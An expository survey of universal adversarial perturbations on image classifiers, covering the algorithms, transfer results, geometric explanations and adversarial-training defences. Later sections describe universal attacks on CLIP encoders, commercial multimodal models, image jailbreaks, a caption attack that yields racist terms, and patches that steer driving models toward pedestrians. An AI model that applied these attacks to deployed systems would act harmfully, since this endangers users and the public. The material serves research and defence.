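The algorithm accepts any new label, but the perturbed images do not spread evenly over the 1,000 possibilities. The researchers drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one point per label and an arrow from label i to label j if most images of class i received label j after the perturbation. The graph split into separate groups, and in each, most arrows led to a single label. The researchers called these "dominant labels" and suggested, without testing the idea, that their regions occupy a large part of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

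Radji also found a few dominant labels among his 20 classes. His network often gave a perturbed image a label related to the original, such as dog instead of cat.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured the effect for a later attack that changes the network's internal features. The most common label accounted for 35% of the perturbed images on AlexNet and 93% on VGG-16 and VGG-19, compared with an average of 0.1% per label. They also gave each of nine networks the perturbation without a photograph, and every network assigned it the label that was most common among the perturbed images. For GoogLeNet and both VGG networks, this label was "brain coral".

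This suggests a different explanation from the one that motivated the algorithm. The vector may contain features of an object that the network recognises, and these may outweigh the features of the photograph. Both explanations can be true, since a label whose score rises strongly with one texture will cover a large region of images containing that texture. But Ye and colleagues designed their attack to pull features in a new direction, so vectors built from DeepFool steps may show the effect less strongly.

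### Transfer to other networks

An attacker may not have access to the target network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each vector on the other five networks. They used only vectors under the maximum-norm limit of 10, so the results do not show how well the Euclidean vectors transfer. Each row of the table gives the network for which they computed the vector, and each column gives the network on which they tested it.

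| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
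| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

On average, a vector changed 52% of the labels on a network other than its own. Vectors transferred best between networks of similar design. Swapping the VGG-16 and VGG-19 vectors lowered their success rates by only about 5 percentage points. These two vectors also transferred best overall, changing more than 53% of the labels on every network tested, so the group suggested using a VGG-19 vector to attack an unknown network.

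The reruns make this advice less certain. Under the same limit, Dai and Shu's VGG-19 vector changed 63.9% of GoogLeNet's labels, and Zhang and colleagues' changed 36.6%. Dai and Shu's GoogLeNet vector was the most effective of all on its own network, at 87.0%, but it changed only 17% to 23% of labels on six others. Zhang and colleagues' GoogLeNet vector changed only 55.0% of labels on its own network but 30% to 50% on others. A longer search may fit v more closely to one network and make it transfer less well, though the two groups' code and networks may also have differed.

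### Fine-tuning as a defence

The group also tried to make VGG-F robust by training it on perturbed images, again limiting the perturbations by maximum norm rather than Euclidean norm. They computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more passes through its training set, giving each image a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten. They kept the perturbation's direction but adjusted its length to the smallest that changed the image's label, because adding the full vector every time led to more overfitting.

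A new universal perturbation computed for the fine-tuned network had a fooling rate of 76.2% on the validation set, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also slightly raised the error on clean images. Repeating the whole procedure with ten new vectors raised the fooling rate to 80.0%, and further repetitions did not bring it below 76.2%.

The defence probably failed because universal perturbations are so diverse. Training can make a network robust to ten directions while leaving it sensitive to many others that are almost perpendicular to them. The test therefore needed a new vector computed after training, since the old ones could have made the network look much more robust than it was.

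Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained a better result with a similar method, but in an easier setting. They considered attacks aimed at one chosen label and assumed the defender knew this label when computing the pool of ten vectors. Averaged over six networks, fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from about 77% to 22% without reducing accuracy on clean images. The networks still classified fewer than half of the perturbed images correctly. They also appear to have tested the fine-tuned networks on vectors computed before fine-tuning, which is a weaker test than the one in 2016.

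Shafahi and colleagues replaced the fixed pool with a single vector v that changes throughout training. After each batch of images, they updated the network's weights to reduce its error and then updated v to increase it, so the network never had long to adapt to one direction. They trained AlexNet this way on ImageNet and attacked it with new vectors under the maximum-norm limit of 10. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 56.4% to 49.5%.

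## Why one vector can change the labels of most images

A universal perturbation must move many images towards their boundaries at once, so its length depends on the angles between the boundary normals at different images. Suppose m images each lie at distance R from a flat boundary. If all the normals point the same way, a single vector of length R moves every image to its boundary. If the normals are all perpendicular to one another, the vector must have a component of length R along each of them, so its length is √m × R.

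Between these extremes, suppose that every pair of normals has the same positive cosine c. The shortest vector that reaches all the boundaries then has length

R √(m / (1 + (m − 1)c)),

which never exceeds R/√c, however many images there are. With c = 0.01, a vector ten times as long as R is enough for any number of images. A slight tilt in a common direction therefore makes a universal perturbation possible, as long as the tilt is consistent.

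Opposite normals are worse than perpendicular ones, because a vector that moves one image towards its boundary moves the other image away from its own. This happens in a linear classifier with two labels. The normals for images with the first label all point in one direction, and those for images with the second label point in the opposite direction, so a single vector can change the labels of only one group.

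### The singular values of the normals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured these relations on CaffeNet in 2016. They computed a minimal perturbation, which is normal to the decision boundary, for each of many validation images. They scaled these normals to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix, whose singular values measure how closely the normals align. If n normals are parallel, one singular value is √n and the rest are zero, whereas if they are all perpendicular, every singular value is 1. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, while those of random directions fell slowly. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

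To test whether this subspace matters for universal perturbations, the group drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to new images. The table compares this vector with two others of the same Euclidean length, which is 2,000 when pixel values range from 0 to 255.

| Vector | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random, from the whole image space | 10% |
| Random, from the span of the first 100 singular vectors | 38% |
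| Computed by the universal algorithm | 85% |

The restriction almost quadruples the fooling rate of a random vector, although the vector still points in no particular direction within the subspace.

### Three lengths compared

According to the paper, random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change a typical image's label. By the √d rule from the first section, that length is roughly √d times the image's distance to the boundary. CaffeNet's input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 entries, so √d is about 393 and the distance is about 50.

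| Perturbation | Length | Multiple of the minimal length | Share of an average image's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, for one image | 50 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Universal | 2,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Random noise | 20,000 | 400 | 40% |

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) reports a similar minimal length from direct measurement. DeepFool perturbations had an average length of 64 on AlexNet, which has almost the same design as CaffeNet.

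The universal perturbation is a tenth as long as random noise but 40 times as long as a perturbation made for one image. The normals to the images' decision boundaries must therefore be related, but they are far from parallel. If they were all perpendicular to each other, a vector of this length could reach at most 40² = 1,600 boundaries, or 16% of the 10,000 images used to compute each vector. The actual figure for CaffeNet was 85.4%. The vector would also do nothing to a new image whose normal was perpendicular to all the others.

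The same numbers roughly predict the 38% result. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions typically has a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given normal in that subspace. If every boundary is flat and 50 units away, the component is large enough and has the right sign to cross the boundary 40% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since real normals lie only partly in the subspace and each image has more than one boundary. This explanation also cannot account for a random vector changing more than 50% of the labels on average, because with one flat boundary per image, the vector moves half of the images away from their boundaries.

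A consistent tilt of the normals does not explain the remaining gap. If every pair of normals had the same positive cosine, their sum would point in the best direction. But in the group's experiment, the sum of the images' adversarial perturbations fooled the network much less often than a universal perturbation of comparable length, so many normals probably cancel in the sum. Singular values cannot show this cancellation, because reversing a normal leaves them unchanged.

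### Shared curvature

In a second paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first worked out what flat boundaries could explain. They proved that if almost all normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions, some vector v of length √(em)/δ × R changes the label of all but a share δ of images, provided the attacker may choose between v and −v for each image. The proof shows that vectors drawn at random from the subspace achieve this success rate on average, so at least one vector must achieve it.

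With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the guaranteed length is 82R, or about 4,100 on CaffeNet, twice the length of the actual universal perturbations. The group found that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes. With m = 1,000, the guaranteed length is 13,000, not much shorter than random noise would need to be. The group concluded that a flat model could not fully explain why the networks were so vulnerable.

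Curvature can bring the boundary within reach of vectors that do not point towards its nearest point. Suppose that, in some plane through the image, the region with the current label lies inside a disc of radius ρ. An image at distance R from the edge then reaches it by moving sideways, at right angles to the nearest normal, over a distance of

√(2ρR − R²).

If the boundary were flat, this sideways path would never reach it. With ρ = 10R, the path reaches the boundary after only 4.4R in either direction. A sideways vector of length 40R crosses even a very slightly curved boundary, with ρ up to about 800R.

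The group calls a boundary that bends around the image in this way positively curved. If many images share directions of positive curvature, one vector along those directions can change all their labels, whether or not their normals are related. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every image is at the same distance from its boundary, which serves as the unit of length. The group made this assumption for simplicity and say that the result extends to varying distances.
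- Near almost every image, out to the length of the universal perturbation, the region with the current label lies inside a quadratic surface. (The published inequality has the wrong sign, but the proof uses the right one.)
- There is an m-dimensional subspace in which, for almost every image, all but a share β of directions have curvature of at least κ. The condition applies to the whole plane containing the direction and the image's normal.

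The theorem then guarantees a single vector, with no choice of sign, that changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images and has length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The first term allows for vectors that happen to point slightly away from the nearest boundary. The second term is close to the sideways distance above, because the quadratic condition describes a disc of radius 1/(2κ). The paper's explanation gives the radius as 1/κ. For m = 100 and δ = 0.2, a guaranteed length of 40R requires a disc of radius about 66R.

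### Measurements of the curvature

The group tested this explanation on the CIFAR-10 version of LeNet. At the nearest boundary point for each of 100 training images, they computed the Hessian of the score difference and projected it onto the tangent plane. They averaged these matrices and used the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues to span the shared subspace. On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature in this subspace was clearly positive when it had few dimensions.

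They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise fools the network on most images. These vectors changed nearly 85% of the labels on validation images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images, compared with 100 here. Random vectors from the span of the normals did worse. This is the best evidence for the curvature account, because the two kinds of vector differed only in the subspace they came from.

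The 2016 algorithm does not use curvature, yet the vectors it found on CaffeNet and LeNet also pointed in directions along which the decision boundary was strongly curved. Along random directions, the boundary was nearly flat. The curved subspaces of LeNet and NIN shared several nearly identical directions, which may explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks. A subspace with many usable directions would also explain the diversity of the universal vectors in the previous section.

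These measurements do not establish all the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a minimum curvature in nearly every direction of the subspace, for almost every image, but the group measured an average. It also assumes that the region stays inside the quadratic surface out to the full length of the perturbation, but the group measured curvature only at a point.

### A dispute over the curvature in 2026

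Newer measurements complicate this explanation. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured boundary curvature for 50 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-50 networks built from smooth units, so that second derivatives exist everywhere. Every boundary point curved positively in some directions and negatively in others. For the network with ordinary training, the mean curvature near the images tended to be negative, so the boundary on average bends away from the image.

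This is consistent with the 2017 theorem, which requires positive curvature only in a small shared subspace. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 directions at each point, so the average curvature could be negative even if the boundary curves positively in a few of them. Paiton and colleagues also found mostly negative mean curvature within smaller subspaces, but they built a separate subspace for each image, using perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. They did not test directions shared between images.

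They also object that the earlier group's formula for curvature is wrong. On spheres, where the correct answer is 1 divided by the radius, the formula printed in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis gave large errors. The printed formula omits the step of scaling the gradient to length 1 before projecting. But the 2017 paper describes a true projection onto the tangent plane, which does not have this problem.

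Paiton and colleagues also report errors for a correctly scaled version, but these come from how they averaged. On a circle of radius 0.1, that version returns the correct curvature, 10, and a zero for the direction at right angles to the boundary. Averaging the errors over both values gives 5, the figure in their table. The zero should be left out because it is not a curvature of the boundary. Their objection therefore does not cast doubt on the sign of the curvature measured in 2017. The 2017 paper also does not divide by the gradient's length, which affects the size of the curvature but not its sign.

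Another of their results supports the view that flat boundaries are not enough to explain this. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the closest boundary, then the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They found 50 directions for every image and stopped there. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.25 along an image's tenth direction changed the label for 89 of the 100 images on the network with ordinary training. If all ten class scores were linear, only nine directions could affect their differences, so an exact search would find at most nine. An inexact search might find extra ones, but finding 50 for every image suggests that the boundaries bend considerably over these distances.

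### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations without using boundaries at all. They looked for a vector that changes the output of one of the network's hidden layers as much as possible. For a small perturbation v, the change in layer i is approximately J_i(x)v, where the Jacobian J_i(x) is the matrix of slopes of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. Their vector maximises

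Σ ‖J_i(x)v‖_q^q

over a batch of images x, with the p-norm of v fixed. If p and q are both 2, the answer is the leading singular vector of a tall matrix made by stacking the images' Jacobians. For 64 images on an early layer of VGG-19, they estimated that storing this matrix would take about 30 terabytes. They avoided storing it by using the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose and rescales the result.

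They used q = 10 and changed each entry by at most 10 grey levels. With 64 images, the best vectors reached fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was 56%. When they ran the 2016 algorithm on 128 images, it took about ten minutes and reached only about 20%. They estimated that their own method would reach 60% in about one minute. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) uses the same optimisation problem but also limits the number of pixels that can change.

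The best vectors came from early layers and looked like patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that such a pattern disrupts edge detection, which many networks have in common. This would explain why the VGG-19 vector changed more labels on VGG-16 (60%) and ResNet-50 (47%) than the vectors computed for those networks.

This explanation is weakest in the step from a disturbed layer to a changed label. On VGG-19, the layer with a singular value of 785 gave the 60% fooling rate, while another with a value of 1,275 gave only 33%. The comparison is rough because layers differ in the number and scale of their outputs, but a large disturbance is clearly not enough. The disturbance also has to affect something that later layers use to choose the label.

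Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, apply a similar idea to the gradient of the network's error. Let q_i be the gradient at input i, and suppose that no gradient changes by more than β per unit of distance. Moving a distance α in a direction u of length 1 then raises the error by at least

α(u · q_i) − βα²/2.

The best α for each input gives an increase of (u · q_i)²/(2β). The direction u with the largest average increase is the leading eigenvector of the average of q_i q_iᵀ. This is almost the 2016 singular-value calculation, except that inputs with longer gradients get more weight. It has the same limitation. Because α can be positive for one input and negative for another, a fixed vector along u may still move some inputs the wrong way.

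Lei and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals, so their results may not carry over to images. With one code and at a fixed noise level, one network failed on about 1 message in 2,200 without a perturbation, 1 in 1,700 with a random vector and 1 in 150 with the eigenvector of the same length.

### The perturbation as a feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, argue for the previous section's explanation that the vector contains features of its own. They treat the image as background noise. They fed the image, the vector and their sum to the network separately, then measured how closely the full set of class scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

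In a first check of the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, the sum of the two photographs received the label of one of them in 445 pairs. In 96% of those 445 pairs, the label was that of the photograph with the higher correlation.

The next test used a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 classify images as "sea lion". The model's scores for the perturbed image correlated more strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone than with its scores for the original image, where the correlation was close to zero. A universal perturbation with no target label also influenced the scores more than the image did, but by a smaller margin. When the perturbation was made for a single image, the image had more influence, and the perturbation on its own resembled noise. The main comparison used one randomly chosen photograph, and a supplement gives further cases.

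If photographs are only background, the attacker should not need the network's own training images. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations from four collections of photographs and averaged the results over eight target labels. The table gives these averages for GoogLeNet on ImageNet images.

| Images used to compute the perturbation | Fooled into any wrong label | Fooled into the target label |
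|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| MS-COCO, everyday scenes | 76.8% | 59.8% |
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects | 76.7% | 58.9% |
| Places365, locations | 76.4% | 60.0% |

The choice of photographs made almost no difference, but using white images or Gaussian noise as the background gave worse results. Training the perturbation seems to require the textures and shapes of real photographs, whatever their subjects.

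Transfer between networks is harder to explain this way. The sea lion perturbations, computed from MS-COCO, fooled networks of other families on 35% to 60% of images, but produced the label "sea lion" on fewer than 2%. This result fits better with Khrulkov and Oseledets' proposal that perturbations cause general disruption in a network's early layers. The target label did transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19, on 14% of images in one direction and 45% in the other.

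### Where the accounts meet

All these accounts attribute universal perturbations to directions that affect many images, which would explain why a vector computed from a small sample works on new photographs. Testing the reversed perturbation, −v, helps to distinguish the accounts. If normals with a common tilt were the cause, −v would move images away from the boundaries that v reaches. Under the curvature account, −v should work about as well as v, because a sideways path meets a curved boundary in both directions. The Jacobian account implies the same, because −v disturbs a layer by the same amount as v. The feature account has no clear implication for −v, because the network may or may not respond to the negative of a pattern as it does to the pattern itself.

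Jetley and colleagues tested this along the most positively curved directions, which they computed separately for each class. Moving an image either way along such a direction raised the score for the corresponding class until it overtook the others. On a CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting a faint diamond pattern made the network label images of other classes "frog". The result supports the curvature account, but also shows that the curved direction acts as a feature of one class. The network's output seems to depend on the amount of the pattern and very little on whether its light and dark parts are swapped.

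The two accounts may therefore describe the same directions. The 2016 algorithm found vectors along curved directions without relying on curvature, so the method of Zhang and colleagues could do the same, although they stress that it does not rely on curvature. The feature account would be an alternative to the curvature account if strong universal perturbations also existed along directions in which the boundary was flat, but Jetley and colleagues found that moving along flat directions barely changed the class scores.

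They also found that networks depend on the curved directions for ordinary classification. When they kept only the part of each image that lay along the most curved directions, the networks often retained much of their accuracy. This is a problem for the defence suggested in the 2017 paper, which is to train networks so that the shared curved directions disappear, because removing a network's response to those directions would also remove information it uses to recognise objects.

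*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a possible reason why different networks share weaknesses. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap, which is called superposition. According to the paper, a perturbation can exploit this overlap to strengthen one class and weaken another at the same time. Correlations in the training data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data could have similar weak directions. The paper presents superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and its argument concerns attacks in general. For universal perturbations, the sea lion results suggest that networks of different families share the weak directions more than they share the labels those directions lead to.

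## Later universal attacks and how current models fare

The 2016 algorithm works through its images one at a time, and a step that helps one image can undo the progress on another. In 2018, several groups replaced it with gradient ascent on a single objective, the network's average error over all the images:

maximise (1/N) Σ L(x_i + δ, y_i) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ξ.

Here δ is the universal perturbation, y_i is the label of image x_i and L is the network's training error. This is a fixed-budget attack on many images at once.

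### Mini-batches and the clipped loss

Computing the average over thousands of images before every step would be slow, so the attacker draws a small random batch B and updates

δ ← Π(δ + η (1/|B|) Σ ∇L(x_i + δ, y_i)),

where the sum runs over the batch, η is the step size and Π projects the result back within the limit, as the 2016 algorithm does. Under the maximum norm, attackers usually step along the sign of the gradient. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) recommends mini-batches because a perturbation typically needs many images to work on new ones.

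*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) points out that this objective differs from the 2016 objective, which was to change labels. The usual training error is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and it has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation raises the error on one image out of ten to 30 and leaves the other nine with p = 0.9, for an average error of 3.09. Another lowers p to 0.1 on all ten images and gives most of the remaining probability to a wrong label, for an average error of only 2.30. The attacker would choose the first perturbation, even though it causes only one image to be misclassified and the second causes all ten to be.

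Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's error at a constant β. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) explains that this stops any single image from dominating the total. With β = 3, the averages in the example become 0.39 and 2.30, so the second perturbation ranks higher. An image whose error exceeds the cap also has a zero gradient, so later steps depend only on the images below it. With C labels, at least one has a probability of 1/C or more, so an error above log C (about 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 labels) guarantees a wrong label. A cap below log C may stop the search on an image before its label has changed.

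### Generators, hidden features and selected classes

In the attack that Hayes and Danezis published in 2018, a generator network G turns a list of random numbers z into a perturbation. The attacker trains G to minimise the correct label's margin on x + G(z), averaged over many images x and many draws of z, plus a penalty on the perturbation's size. Each new z can then give a new perturbation without another search, but G may return almost the same perturbation for every z. To prevent this, Mopuri and colleagues added a training term that favours perturbations with different effects on the same image.

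Data-free methods need the network but no photographs. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu feed δ to the network on its own and maximise

Σ log ‖h_i(δ)‖,

where h_i(δ) is the output of hidden layer i. The logarithm stops layers with large outputs from dominating, since doubling any layer's output adds the same amount. The method shares the weakness of the singular-vector attack in the previous section, because a large disturbance in a hidden layer may not change the label.

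Class-selective perturbations change the labels of some classes and leave the rest alone. The group that ran the "sea lion" experiments computed them by minimising a weighted sum of the correct label's margin on images from the chosen classes and the ordinary training error on all other images. Such an attack is harder to notice from a system's overall error rate, especially if the chosen classes are rare.

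Evolutionary methods do without gradients. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, keep a population of candidate perturbations, combine pairs of successful ones and randomly change some entries. They score each candidate by

misclassification rate − λ max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε),

and lower the limit ε from 85 to 35 during the search. They also change the batch of images periodically to avoid overfitting. After 64 generations, accuracy on ImageNet had fallen from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

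The size of these perturbations is uncertain because the paper describes ε both as a limit on the norm and as a limit on the mean squared error. If ε limits the Euclidean norm of inputs with the usual ImageNet scaling, an ε of 35 corresponds to about 2,000 for pixels from 0 to 255, the same as the Euclidean limit used in 2016.

### Principal components and channel decoders

The principal-component method of Lei and colleagues takes the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix, the average of q_i q_iᵀ over the gradients q_i, and scales it to the allowed length, so it needs no step-by-step search. The average-loss attack instead starts along the mean of the gradients. If half the gradients are (3, 0) and half are (−3, 0), the mean is zero, but the eigenvector still points along the first axis, the most sensitive direction.

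The group tested the method on decoders that contain abrupt operations, such as taking the sign of a number. To get usable gradients, they averaged the error over small amounts of added Gaussian noise. They also proved that the estimated direction approaches the true one at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of inputs, provided that the true matrix's largest eigenvalue is clearly separated from its second largest.

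The table gives the number of messages per failure at the highest signal quality tested. ECCT and CrossMPT are transformer networks, and polar and LDPC are families of error-correcting codes. The last column gives the results for an attack that computes a new perturbation for every message.

| Decoder and code | No perturbation | Random vector | Universal, gradient ascent | Universal, principal component | One per message |
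|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT, polar (128,64) | 1,400 | 610 | 98 | 58 | 8 |
| CrossMPT, polar (128,64) | 10,000 | 4,500 | 570 | 190 | 19 |
| CrossMPT, LDPC (49,24) | 50,000 | 9,800 | 640 | 340 | 26 |
| CrossMPT, LDPC (121,60) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 510 | 190 | 30 |

The principal component did more damage than gradient ascent in every row, although it takes less computation. Universal directions also transferred between networks. On the LDPC (121,60) code, a vector computed for ECCT raised CrossMPT's failure rate from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 880. The same vector barely affected sum-product decoding, a traditional algorithm, whose failure rate rose from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 11,000.

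However, the stated size of the perturbations cannot be right. The paper limits their length to 0.001 times that of the received signal. The channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so by the argument behind randomised smoothing, a fixed vector of length s can raise any decoder's failure rate from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s/σ). For the last row of the table, σ is about 0.50 and s about 0.012, so the rate could rise from 1 in 17,000 to no more than about 1 in 15,000. Even the random vector produced a higher rate than this. Elsewhere the paper describes the budget as a thousandth of the signal's energy, which would allow a longer vector and a rate of up to 1 in 960. Both universal attacks exceeded that rate too. The perturbations were therefore longer than stated, or they were not the same for every message. If all the methods had the same true budget, their ranking is still evidence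 of shared adversarial directions in domains other than images, but the results do not establish how small a perturbation is enough.

### Image-text encoders

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use an encoder from the CLIP family. CLIP trains two networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The user classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "an image of a dog". Developers often reuse a public encoder, so a perturbation that fools it may also affect the systems built on it.

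*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) looks for a perturbation δ that minimises the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of x and x + δ. Cosine similarity cannot go below −1, so this objective needs no clipping. At each step, the attack uses only a few encoders from a pool of up to 64 public ones, favouring those that the perturbation fools least and those rarely used so far.

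The group tested the perturbations on nine encoders outside the pool. They measured success by the share of clean accuracy each encoder lost, averaged over eight datasets. The perturbations could change each entry by at most 12 grey levels.

| Encoders in the pool | Noise, maximum norm | Noise, Euclidean penalty | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | not run | not run |
| 16 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 49.9% |
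| 32 | 73.6% | 82.9% | 55.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 89.7% | 96.0% |

With a single encoder, the method did only slightly better than TRM-UAP, a data-free attack computed on GoogLeNet, which reached 42.0%, so most of the gain came from using many encoders. The choice of photographs mattered less; with 16 encoders, replacing ImageNet with MS-COCO lowered the success rate from 69.2% to 65.4%.

The second and third columns of results are harder to interpret. The Euclidean version penalises the perturbation's length but does not cap it, and the group weakened this penalty for larger pools. They also relaxed the penalty on patch size. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer perturbations and larger patches.

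The maximum-norm noise also affected four open vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model. On MS-COCO photographs, a standard score for how closely a model's captions match human ones fell by 64% for BLIP2, 53% for OpenFlamingo-3B, 30% for LLaVA-7B and 29% for MiniGPT-4. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images, fell by between 18% and 54%. These models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current systems. *LAMP* (2026) extends universal attacks to models that read several images at once, again computing the perturbation on public models.

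### Commercial models

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models with noise of up to 16 grey levels per entry, aiming to make a model describe any photograph as if it showed a chosen target image. For each of 100 targets, they used public encoders to compute one perturbation from 20 photographs, then tested it on 30 others. They counted a success when the model's captions for the perturbed photograph and the target had a similarity score above 0.3. They also checked for three keywords from the target.

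| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 52.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 56.7% | 52.6% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 15.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% |

The threshold is lenient, since at least 9.7% of the trials on GPT-4o counted as successes even though the caption contained none of the keywords. But chance does not explain the results, because perturbations made for individual photographs succeeded on only about 3% of new photographs.

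Computing a perturbation from more photographs made it much more likely to work on new ones. Perturbations computed from two photographs succeeded on GPT-4o for 95% of the photographs used in the search but only 9% of new ones. With 20 photographs, the figures were 85.5% and 61.7%.

Lu and colleagues also tested later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. There appear to be no published tests of universal perturbations on the commercial models released in the second half of 2026, so the rates in the table are not estimates for those models.

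### Captions, driving and other harmful outputs

Some recent attacks aim for output that would be harmful in use, rather than a wrong caption or label, which may do no harm. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes universal "jailbreaks", such as an image and text optimised together to make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports an attack that makes the captioning model BLIP produce chosen captions, including racist terms and slang that keyword filters miss. The attack uses the model's gradients and replaces seven small squares, about 1.2% of the image, with no limit on how much their pixels change. Parekh computed the squares from 20 photographs and reports that the model produced the chosen caption for 94% to 96% of images. Success varied with the word. "Pillow" succeeded on 98% of images with seven squares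 and 76% with three, while "dough" succeeded on 86% and 24%. Spreading the changes over the image required altering 25% to 35% of its pixels for a similar success rate.

Attacks on driving models have used both patches and noise. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator to make three vision-language models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning towards a barrier. They computed the patches using only the models' answers, without gradients. A patch optimised for all three models together succeeded 64.3% of the time on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD.

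The paper's headline figures of 73% to 91% are ratios between success rates. For example, the LeapVAD patch succeeded 71.7% of the time on its own model and 65.2% on Dolphins at the crossing, a ratio of 91%. The group ran only five trials per scenario for each combination of patch and model, all in simulation, so the rates on real roads could be very different.

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked three networks that turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands, using noise of at most 2 or 5 grey levels. Their loss falls exponentially as the error on an image grows, so images with large errors contribute little to the gradient, much as with clipping. The average steering error was 29.2 degrees for CILRS, 25.6 for CILR and 3.5 for MotionTransformer, and average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h.

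These perturbations are universal in a narrower sense than those of 2016, because the attack computes a separate one for each recorded video of 15 to 66 frames, using full access to the network. A perturbation that works throughout one short drive may not work on another road. The recording also doesn't change in response to a wrong command, so the test can't show where the car would have gone.

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that controls a simulated walking figure from images. With changes of up to 24 grey levels, an existing universal attack, which adds the same perturbation to every frame, reduced the agent's total reward by 23%, from 952 to 731. Their own attack recomputed the perturbation for each frame within a 32-dimensional subspace of the 12,288-dimensional input and reduced the reward by 26%, only three percentage points more.

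### Adversarial training against universal attacks

Fine-tuning on ten fixed perturbations failed in 2016 because the attacker could find new ones. Later defences therefore compute perturbations throughout training. They look for network weights w that solve

min over w, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ξ, of (1/N) Σ L(w, x_i + δ, y_i).

Shafahi and colleagues address this problem with a single perturbation that they update during training, and report that this takes almost no more computation than ordinary training. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* treats the problem as a contest between a classifier and an attacker, and trains the classifier against both the latest perturbation and those from earlier rounds. Shared adversarial training computes one perturbation for each group of images, rather than one for each image or one for the whole dataset.

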